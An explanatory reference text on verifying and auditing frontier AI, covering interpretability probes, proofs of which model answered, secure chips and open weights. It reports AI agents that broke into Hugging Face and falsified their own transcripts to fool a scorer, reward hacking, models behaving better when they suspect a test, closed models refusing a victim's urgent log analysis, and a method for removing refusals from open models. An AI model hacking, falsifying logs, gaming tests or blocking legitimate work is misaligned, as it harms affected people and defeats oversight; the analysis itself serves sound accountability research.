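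Deeper in the Risk Report, Anthropic admitted to a lapse that The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considered more serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, noted that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Outsiders might never have learned of it without the Risk Report, so Anthropic deserves credit for including it. But the gap lasted 11 months, and most reporters who covered the document left it out.

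The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz often publishes a long, close analysis of these documents within days. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) picked out several other admissions from August, including that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the reports on 28 models from nine companies into trading cards with scores and short summaries, to make them easier to compare. Volunteers and small projects like these do much of the analysis, and the public depends on their having the time.

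At least one company has changed a safeguard within days of disclosing it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help to people developing rival frontier models, and that these users would not be able to see the restriction. A reader copied the passage into Hacker News' discussion of the *System Card* less than an hour after the discussion opened. Two days later, the document's changelog recorded a new version of the safeguard, which passed such requests to one of the company's Opus models and, as Anthropic put it, was no longer "different in nature" from Fable 5's other safeguards.

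Anthropic did not say in the changelog why it made the change, and it may have had other reasons. But the circumstances favoured a response. The disclosure took a few sentences, the programmers it affected understood it at once and could buy from a competitor, and the fix was easy. A finding that a model is slightly harder to monitor has none of these advantages. It has no immediate effect on anyone's work, and the remedy might be to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

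Candour can also put a company at a disadvantage. Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks could expose a developer to lawsuits, while good scores on tests of ability help sales. Anthropic's admissions in August produced critical headlines, and a company that had never looked for such problems would have had none to admit. If customers and journalists punish companies more for disclosing problems than for staying silent, companies will learn to publish less.

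### Which secrets are legitimate

Some information would help attackers more than the public. If a company published the exact rules its monitoring system uses to spot stolen passwords or suspicious downloads, thieves could use them to avoid detection. The company can still describe its protections in general terms. Anthropic and Google both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but they disclosed enough about how they protect their weights to earn the point in the index.

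Tests for dangerous knowledge need more secrecy. Publishing a model's best answers to questions about making a pathogen would give readers the help the test was meant to detect. Even harmless test questions lose their value once they are public, because they can end up in the training data of later models. But a company can withhold the questions and still publish the scores, the number of people who took part and the result that would have worried it.

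Claims about trade secrets are harder to judge. Google told the index's researchers that figures for computing power, combined with a model's size and a summary of its data, could help competitors work out its methods. This is plausible, since companies spend billions developing such methods. Anthropic gave the same brief statement about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators, so it is impossible to tell which information is commercially valuable and which is merely inconvenient to disclose. A competitor would probably learn much less from total energy use, for example, than from a description of the architecture.

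Another motive for keeping training data secret is to avoid lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for using their work without permission, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. This is a poor justification for secrecy, though, because it withholds information from people who may have a claim against the company.

A company can withhold parts of a report from the public but still show them to reviewers. In a risk report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it blacked out text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The public cannot tell which reason applies to a particular passage, but Anthropic asks the internal and outside reviewers who see the full text whether it was right to hide it.

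## Can anyone check an AI system by reading its code?

A reviewer who sees the full text of a risk report still has to take the company's word for most of it. Inspectors of other software can examine the product itself. Nevada's gambling regulators, for example, examine the program in a new type of slot machine before casinos may install it. A programmer wrote the odds into that program, so an inspector who knows the programming language can find them. Amodei has written that generative AI is opaque in a fundamentally different way from ordinary software, in which a person specifically programmed each behaviour. Even if a company handed over all the code for its model, an inspector would find no line that determines which questions the model answers.

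### Short code, long weights

The program that runs a language model can be only about a thousand lines long. It loads the model's weights, which are tables of numbers. To get the probabilities for the next token, it multiplies lists of numbers by these tables, layer after layer, and applies a few simple functions in between. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Companies use much longer programs to serve millions of customers, but much of the extra code makes this arithmetic run quickly on many chips.

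A good programmer could read the short version of the code in an afternoon and know exactly what arithmetic the computer does. The programmer still couldn't tell whether the model would help someone make a poison, because the same code can run a model that refuses or one that agrees, depending on the weights.

The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more. Someone who read one weight a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion. A computer can scan them in minutes, but they are hard to interpret because a single weight, such as 0.0173, means nothing by itself. The same weight is used in calculations about subjects as different as cooking and calculus, and any one fact or habit depends on a great many weights at once.

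Even inspecting a model's weights is not enough to know what answers customers will get. Anthropic briefly planned to secretly give weaker help to people developing rival models, without changing the trained model. A classifier would have identified these users, and other software would then have changed their prompts, attached small sets of extra weights or used "steering vectors", which are numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push it towards some behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could use the same methods to alter answers for one political party or one person, then quickly remove the change. Outsiders would find this very hard to notice.

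Reading code helps most with this surrounding software, because people (or their AI agents) wrote it to do particular things. For example, Anthropic's weapons filters failed to cover contractors' conversations for 11 months. An inspector might have found that gap without understanding the model's weights, because ordinary software controls whether a filter is on for a group of users.

### What the training records can show

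An inspector reading the training code could confirm, for example, that it removes documents about dangerous viruses before training begins. But the code does not show whether the model inferred similar information from the remaining biology textbooks. The inspector would also need to know which version of the code the company ran, since engineers change it constantly.

Records of a model's training data would settle some disputes that companies' general public descriptions of the data cannot. An inspector could search the records for a particular novel or for the questions in a safety test. Reading all 20 trillion tokens at five a second would take about 127,000 years, but text, unlike weights, is easy to search. Predicting what the model will learn from the text is much harder, because the effect of one document depends on all the others.

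Reward definitions, the rules for scoring a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, show what behaviour the company was trying to encourage. Suppose a model earns a point when the program it writes passes a set of tests. An inspector reading this rule might notice that the model could also earn the point by editing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) compares AI agents to "amoral students with a mostly-absent teacher". A capable model may also find loopholes that a careful inspector misses. And when another model awards the points, part of the scoring rule is in that model's weights, which nobody can read either.

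Logs are the best evidence of what a system did, provided they are complete and unaltered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post drawing on the published investigations, reports that outside investigators used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and written reasoning. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated and could not rule out that they had missed better ones. A company can reduce this problem by sending logs straight to a separate computer where neither the agents nor most staff can alter them.

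### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

The classic argument against relying on code predates today's language models. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) considered programs that help officials decide whose taxes to audit or who gets a visa. Many legal scholars wanted governments to publish the code, but Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued that publishing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold such a system to account.

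Reading the code is not enough to check an AI system, partly because experts miss errors. The Heartbleed flaw, which put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It passed an open review and went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial tools for finding that kind of error missed it. A program's behaviour can also depend on things outside its code, such as the time of day or the version of other software it uses. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system learns, not the rule it learned. Finally, someone who has read the published rule may still wonder whether officials used it in their own case.

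Running the program helps, but a tester can try only some of the possible inputs, so testing works best when combined with reading the code. If the code of a loan program shows that it treats all incomes above $50,000 alike, one test with an income of $60,000 covers every other income in that range. The code that runs a language model contains no such rules, so a tester who sees the model refuse one request cannot be sure that it will refuse the same request in different words.

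Kroll and colleagues also cite a mathematical limit, Rice's theorem of 1953. It shows that no checking program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program ever deletes a file. This applies to any question about programs' behaviour that doesn't have the same answer for all of them. Suppose a checker for file deletion did exist. Someone could take any program, X, and write a new program that runs X in a sealed-off space and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if X eventually finishes, so the checker would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing had already proved in the 1930s that no method can work this out for every program.

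Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can prove a great deal about particular programs, especially those designed for it. Aerospace engineers have used such proofs to ensure that guidance software never crashes, and some programming languages make the Heartbleed mistake impossible. These proofs have always been laborious, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on how language models are making them feasible "at a much larger scale". This could soon benefit the software around a model.

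For the model itself, the main obstacle is size. A language model with a limit on the length of its input has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a tester could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. (An AI agent that can write and run programs of its own is closer to the case Rice had in mind.)

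Kroll and colleagues argue that source code is often unnecessary because an organisation can use cryptography to prove that it followed a fixed rule without publishing the rule or anyone's private data. Their main example is the lottery for some US immigration visas. Publishing the lottery's code would not reassure a losing applicant, because officials could rerun it until a friend won. A better design would make officials lock in the code and the list of applicants beforehand, use random numbers they could not choose, and then prove that the result followed from these inputs.

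This works well for a lottery because people can define a fair one precisely, but nobody has managed to write "does not help terrorists" as a mathematical condition on a model's outputs. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving an organisation applied its rule consistently does not make the rule good, a limit that matters much more for a frontier model than for a lottery.

Developers should not use this difficulty as an excuse. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that software can be too mysterious for anyone to be accountable for it. A footnote in the 2017 article makes the related point that an organisation using a system nobody can interpret has chosen to do so.

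### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations mean. They mostly study activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text. The weights are the same in every conversation, but the activations change with each token, so they can reveal something about what the model is doing at that moment.

One simple tool is a probe. Researchers record activations from many examples in which a model cheated and many in which it did not. They then fit a weighted sum, s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, where each a is an activation and each w is a weight chosen to make s high for cheating and low otherwise. The probe can then raise an alarm whenever s passes a set level. This takes very little computation, so a company can run it while the model works. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal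 of reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time. However, a probe finds only the kind of behaviour its makers gave it examples of.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which translates activations into English. The researchers took two copies of the model they wanted to study and trained the first to turn a set of activations into a written description, and the second to recover the original activations from the description alone. The closer the recovered activations were to the originals, the higher the reward for both copies. Activations are harder to recover from a description that leaves out important information, so the descriptions became more informative during training.

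Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the training data. But the tool's training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not for being true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

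Neither tool gives a complete account of how a model works, and the leading teams have largely stopped aiming for one. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team explained on 3 December that it had once hoped to break models down fully into parts people could understand. It now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full explanations have proved difficult, but translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

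Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had changed course in much the same way a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed the pattern of activations that went with this suspicion, and the model then misbehaved more often. They did not need a full map of the model to learn that its test results had been too flattering.

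Lindsey says this work is urgent because companies now monitor their models mainly by reading the models' output, including their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

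Outsiders can use these tools only if a company lets them run the model and record its activations. Anthropic's own team has used them to investigate its models' break-ins. In the OpenAI case, the investigators could not even question the main model involved, and Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in their 91-page report. For now, an auditor can use interpretability to find valuable leads, but not to certify that a model is safe. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical test would detect, even with full access to the weights.

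### Proving which model answered

An auditor who has tested a model thoroughly still needs to know that the company is selling the same one. The company might have retrained it since the test, or a reseller might have substituted a cheaper model. Cryptographers can now offer a proof that the model is the same, without the company revealing its weights.

The company first commits to a set of weights by running them through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, which it publishes. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that matches it or learn anything useful about the weights from it. An auditor can then record that the model with this fingerprint passed certain tests.

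The company then links each reply to the fingerprint by sending with it a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "I have weights that match this fingerprint, and running them on this prompt gives this reply". The person checking the proof learns that the statement is true and nothing else.

Such proofs can be short because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C for three tables, a checker can pick a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. The two results always match if C is right and almost always differ if it is wrong, and the check takes far fewer steps than the full multiplication. Proof systems extend this idea to the whole calculation and add random masking so that the checker learns nothing about the weights. The company must not be able to predict the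 random choices, so the system derives them from a fingerprint of what the company has already committed to.

Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 10,000 numbers by one of 10,000 by 10,000 takes 10^11 multiplications. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof in which the number of equations to satisfy grows with the number of entries in the two tables. Here the tables have 1.1 × 10^8 entries, about 900 times fewer than the number of multiplications.

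The main obstacle has been the cost of producing the proofs. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the costs.

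| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing a proof | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra chip time | About 72 times that of running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

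Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds, making it more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have differed.

An overhead of 72 times is still far too much for every reply, but a company could prove a random sample. The company would first commit to a log of all its replies, so that it could not change them later, and the auditor would then choose which ones it had to prove. If the company had used a different model for 1% of replies, the chance that a sample of 500 would miss all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Proving one reply in every thousand would add only about 7% to the cost of running the model.

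Faster methods exist for people who can accept less certainty. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, describe checks about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. A trusted party can also run the model again on the same prompt and compare the replies. This is difficult because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when added from the left, because it would round away each 0.4, but 101 when added from the right. Such small differences can occasionally change a word in the reply, and everything after it.

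FlashProve is a prototype with weaknesses that its developers acknowledge. They used Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to prove its main security guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run match. Someone has to compare them by hand, so people who use FlashProve to avoid trusting a company's model must still trust some ordinary code.

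Even if the proof shows that a company ran the right weights, the company could also have added secret instructions to the prompt. A user would catch this only if the proof covered the whole prompt and the user knew what the prompt should contain. Constantin mentions that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company's chips were serving approved models. They would need a list of all the company's chips, because proofs from some chips don't show what the others are doing.

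### Using secure chips instead

Secure hardware offers evidence that is easier to produce. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it takes a fingerprint of the loaded software, which can include the model's weights, and signs that fingerprint with the key. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with the one the auditor approved. The chip also encrypts the data in its memory, so that even the owner of the building cannot easily read or change it. Anthropic has worked with the security company Pattern Labs on a version that protects both customers' conversations and Anthropic's own weights.

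The chip does the model's calculations in the normal way, so this takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed it well and kept the keys safe. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, reports that current versions give only limited protection against skilled attackers who can physically handle the chips. They are also usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A company checking a supplier may accept these risks, but two rival governments checking each other probably would not, since each would have the chips in its own buildings and the resources to attack them.

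### Proving how a company trained a model

Proving how a company trained a model is much harder, and researchers at the workshop treated it as future work. If a zero-knowledge proof of training had the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, proving the illustrative three-month training run from the start of this reference would take 18 years on the same 20,000 chips. The overhead might well be higher, because training involves more kinds of calculation than answering a prompt.

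Checking a sample would again be more realistic. The company would commit to its training code and data before training began, then save the weights at regular intervals and publish a fingerprint of each saved copy. If it saved 10,000 copies, an auditor could choose 100 of the intervals between them at random and, in a secure room, rerun the training from the copy at the start of each one. If each rerun produced weights that matched the next fingerprint, the company had probably trained the model as it claimed. The reruns would take about 1% of the original computation, though the auditor would need similar chips and a way to work around the rounding problem.

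A successful check of this kind could confirm how much computing power went into the model, or that the company had used a particular dataset. It would not show that the dataset was harmless. It also would not reveal an undisclosed second training run, which is what a government enforcing a limit on training would most want to find.

Researchers are looking at physical measurements as a way to check what a data centre is doing. Chips use power in different patterns when training a model and when answering prompts, so sensors outside the machines could give a rough idea of the work being done without revealing the company's methods. Another proposal is to have the chips fill their memory with random data and then query them about it. A chip that was also secretly storing a model would not have room for all the data, so some of its answers would be wrong.

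## Does releasing a model's weights give the public control?

An auditor needs a company's records to check how it trained a model, and the company can refuse to provide them. Some developers publish the finished weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and study the model without permission. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December. People who download such a model gain a lot of control over their own copy but no say in what the developer builds next. Once copies are in circulation, nobody, including the developer, can withdraw the model.

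### Degrees of openness

Outsiders can do more with a model if the developer also publishes its training code and data.

| What the developer provides | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Claude | Send prompts and study the replies |
| Weights | Ergo | Run, inspect and modify a private copy |
| Weights and training code | Kimi K3 (in part) | Study the training methods and reuse them |
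| Weights, code and data | Olmo 3 | Search the data, change it and retrain the model |

When a researcher can only query a model, the company can log every prompt, change the model overnight or close the researcher's account. Someone with the weights can keep one version for years, record its activations and train it further on new examples. Outsiders can also try to interpret the weights, though this is still very hard.

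Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. It had published K3's weights and some of its training software, but not the datasets. Other engineers can reuse the software, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that nobody could reproduce K3 from scratch.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights, code and data of its Olmo models, along with copies of the weights saved during training. Its OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's reply word for word. A researcher who suspects that one dataset caused an unwanted behavior can retrain the model without that dataset and compare the two versions. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, repeating its main training run would take 1,000 chips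 about a month. A national laboratory could afford that, but few university departments could. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights, and no developer has published this much about a model that large.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI more strictly than the many people who apply the term to any downloadable model. Its AI definition, published in October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, but must still describe that data.

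Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. Some developers come closer, including Nvidia, which publishes much of the data for its Nemotron models (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Licences also vary. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3's weights. Its Chinese competitor Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

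### What people gain from a private copy

Independent researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission, and publish the results even if the developer dislikes them. They can also repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same model, which is impossible with a closed model that the company has since changed or retired.

People who run a model on their own computers can keep their data private. A hospital, for example, can use one without sending patients' records to a supplier. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone without a signal. Small models also improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

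A private copy also frees its owner from the supplier's rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to analyse the logs of the attack. The models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. This is probably the best example of why defenders want open weights, because safeguards designed to stop attackers blocked a victim with a legitimate and urgent need.

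Open weights make it harder for one supplier to dominate, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. Mozilla found in September that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored only three points lower on a widely used index. Customers with their own copy can also keep using it if the supplier's version is suddenly withdrawn. In June the US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, but it could not have switched off copies on thousands of private computers.

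### What the developers keep

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that open models do much to spread power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they accepted that people can study, reuse and build on these models. But developing a large model also takes chips, data, programming frameworks and people to label and rate examples, and a few companies control most of these. The same companies own the cloud services that most customers would use to run the model. They can also profit from openness, because outsiders find faults and build improvements for free.

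Running the largest open models is expensive. Even at half a byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore rent the model from a company that owns the chips.

Customers can download Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, and run it wherever they like, and Amazon (2026) said that open weights "put them in control of their AI". But Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Amazon's standard hosted version produces more than 400 tokens a second and a "Turbo" version on the company's newest chips reaches 2,200. Amazon can give the weights away and still earn money from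 customers who want speed or convenience.

Moonshot fits the argument less well, since it is a start-up with nothing like Amazon's data centres, yet its model is the better of the two. Public institutions can also build models, as a Swiss consortium did when it trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Concentration is not quite as complete as Widder, Whittaker and West suggest, though the Swiss model is far from the frontier.

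Their argument is stronger about the decisions that shape a model, because the developer makes these before anyone can download it. Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both before making the release version. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker.

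Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of hacking tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still much better at hacking than K3, which solved 33.3%.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, and leaving out the material was probably the responsible choice. But a private company still decided what millions of people could do with the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with theirs. Outsiders cannot check how much difference the cuts made, because Moonshot ran the test internally and did not release the uncut version. Another developer could leave out material about a political event without disclosing it.

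### Nobody can recall a model

When Anthropic's customers objected to a hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5, the company replaced it in two days, because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If Moonshot finds a dangerous fault in K3.1 Pro, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or make them switch. It also cannot see how they use the model or ban someone using it to plan an attack.

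A private copy of a model runs without the company's classifiers, and removing the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests takes little extra work. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described one way to do this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a list of numbers, r. If r is scaled to length 1, the formula a′ = a − (a·r)r removes the part of any set of activations, a, that points in the direction of r.

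Without that part, the models mostly stopped refusing, and their other abilities hardly changed. The researchers could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, without more training. The method worked on all 13 open models they tried.

Some open models will help with potentially harmful tasks without any tampering. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

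The safeguards most likely to last are therefore those a developer applies before release. If it leaves dangerous material out of training, an attacker has to find that material and train the model on it, which takes more skill than removing the model's refusals. The developer can also delay release, which gives defenders time to repair software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. But Z.ai decided for itself how long to wait. A wrong decision to release would do limited harm for most models, but it could be catastrophic for one that could help a novice make a pandemic virus.

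### How far behind open models are

Open models are good enough to compete with closed ones but have not overtaken them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

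Estimates of how far open models lag vary with the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, while *How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight tests with private questions and nine with public ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
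| Raschka | General ability of Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

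The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that the smaller figures make open models look better than they are, perhaps because their training data included some of the public questions. But Epoch AI's October figure for hacking predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so that gap may have narrowed since.

Companies with closed models still lead, and by more than these figures show, because Raschka compared only publicly available models and left out the unreleased ones that companies use to build their successors. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". Open models limit what a company can charge for older abilities, but have much less influence over how it develops new ones.

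The same gap limits what a closed developer can achieve by being careful. If Anthropic restricts a model that is good at hacking, anyone may be able to download a similar one about six months later, perhaps from a country where US law does not apply. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concluded in June that it was no longer possible to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. The debate is not moot, though, because software companies could use those six months to find and fix many flaws.

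### The July 2026 letter and the replies

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the eventual signatories.

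The companies compared open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admitted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But they wrote that closed models can also fail or be misused, and that outsiders may not be able to tell. They also argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models, and that more people examining a model will find more of its faults. The companies asked the government to fund computing power and shared datasets for researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

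They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Amodei says distillation is how Chinese developers get within a few months of the US frontier with fewer chips. If he is right, open models depend partly on the closed models they compete with.

Many of the signatories had something to gain. Axios pointed out that companies selling chips and other infrastructure benefit from any model that increases demand for their products. Google and OpenAI also signed within days, though they keep their best models closed and the letter did not commit them to releasing anything. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as on the opposing side. A signature on this letter is therefore weak evidence that a company wants outsiders to have more control over its own models, although self-interest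 does not make the letter's arguments wrong.

Anthropic did not sign. Critics accused it of wanting to ban its competitors, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had already warned that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping legitimate US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals.

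Amodei disagreed with the letter on safety. He argued that more access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and that biology could be the worst case. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The Hugging Face episode does not settle this disagreement because it involved software, where companies can often repair a flaw within days of finding it.

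The US government debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for biological, hacking and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. This would answer part of Sacks's objection, though Anthropic can more easily afford the tests than a smaller competitor near the threshold. Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

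## What does an outside audit of an AI company involve?

Testing a model before release, as Amodei proposes, would give outsiders information about one product at one moment. An audit can cover much more, including models the company never releases and how its staff use them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or describing a model or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, and assures others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. An audit of a frontier developer would include both verification and evaluation, and the auditors would see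 non-public information.

Anthropic's weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. An evaluator could have missed this by sending thousands of dangerous requests to the public product and finding that the filters worked well. Someone verifying that the filters covered every user would have asked which accounts bypassed them.

### What each kind of access can establish

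In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors needed to see inside both the model and the company.

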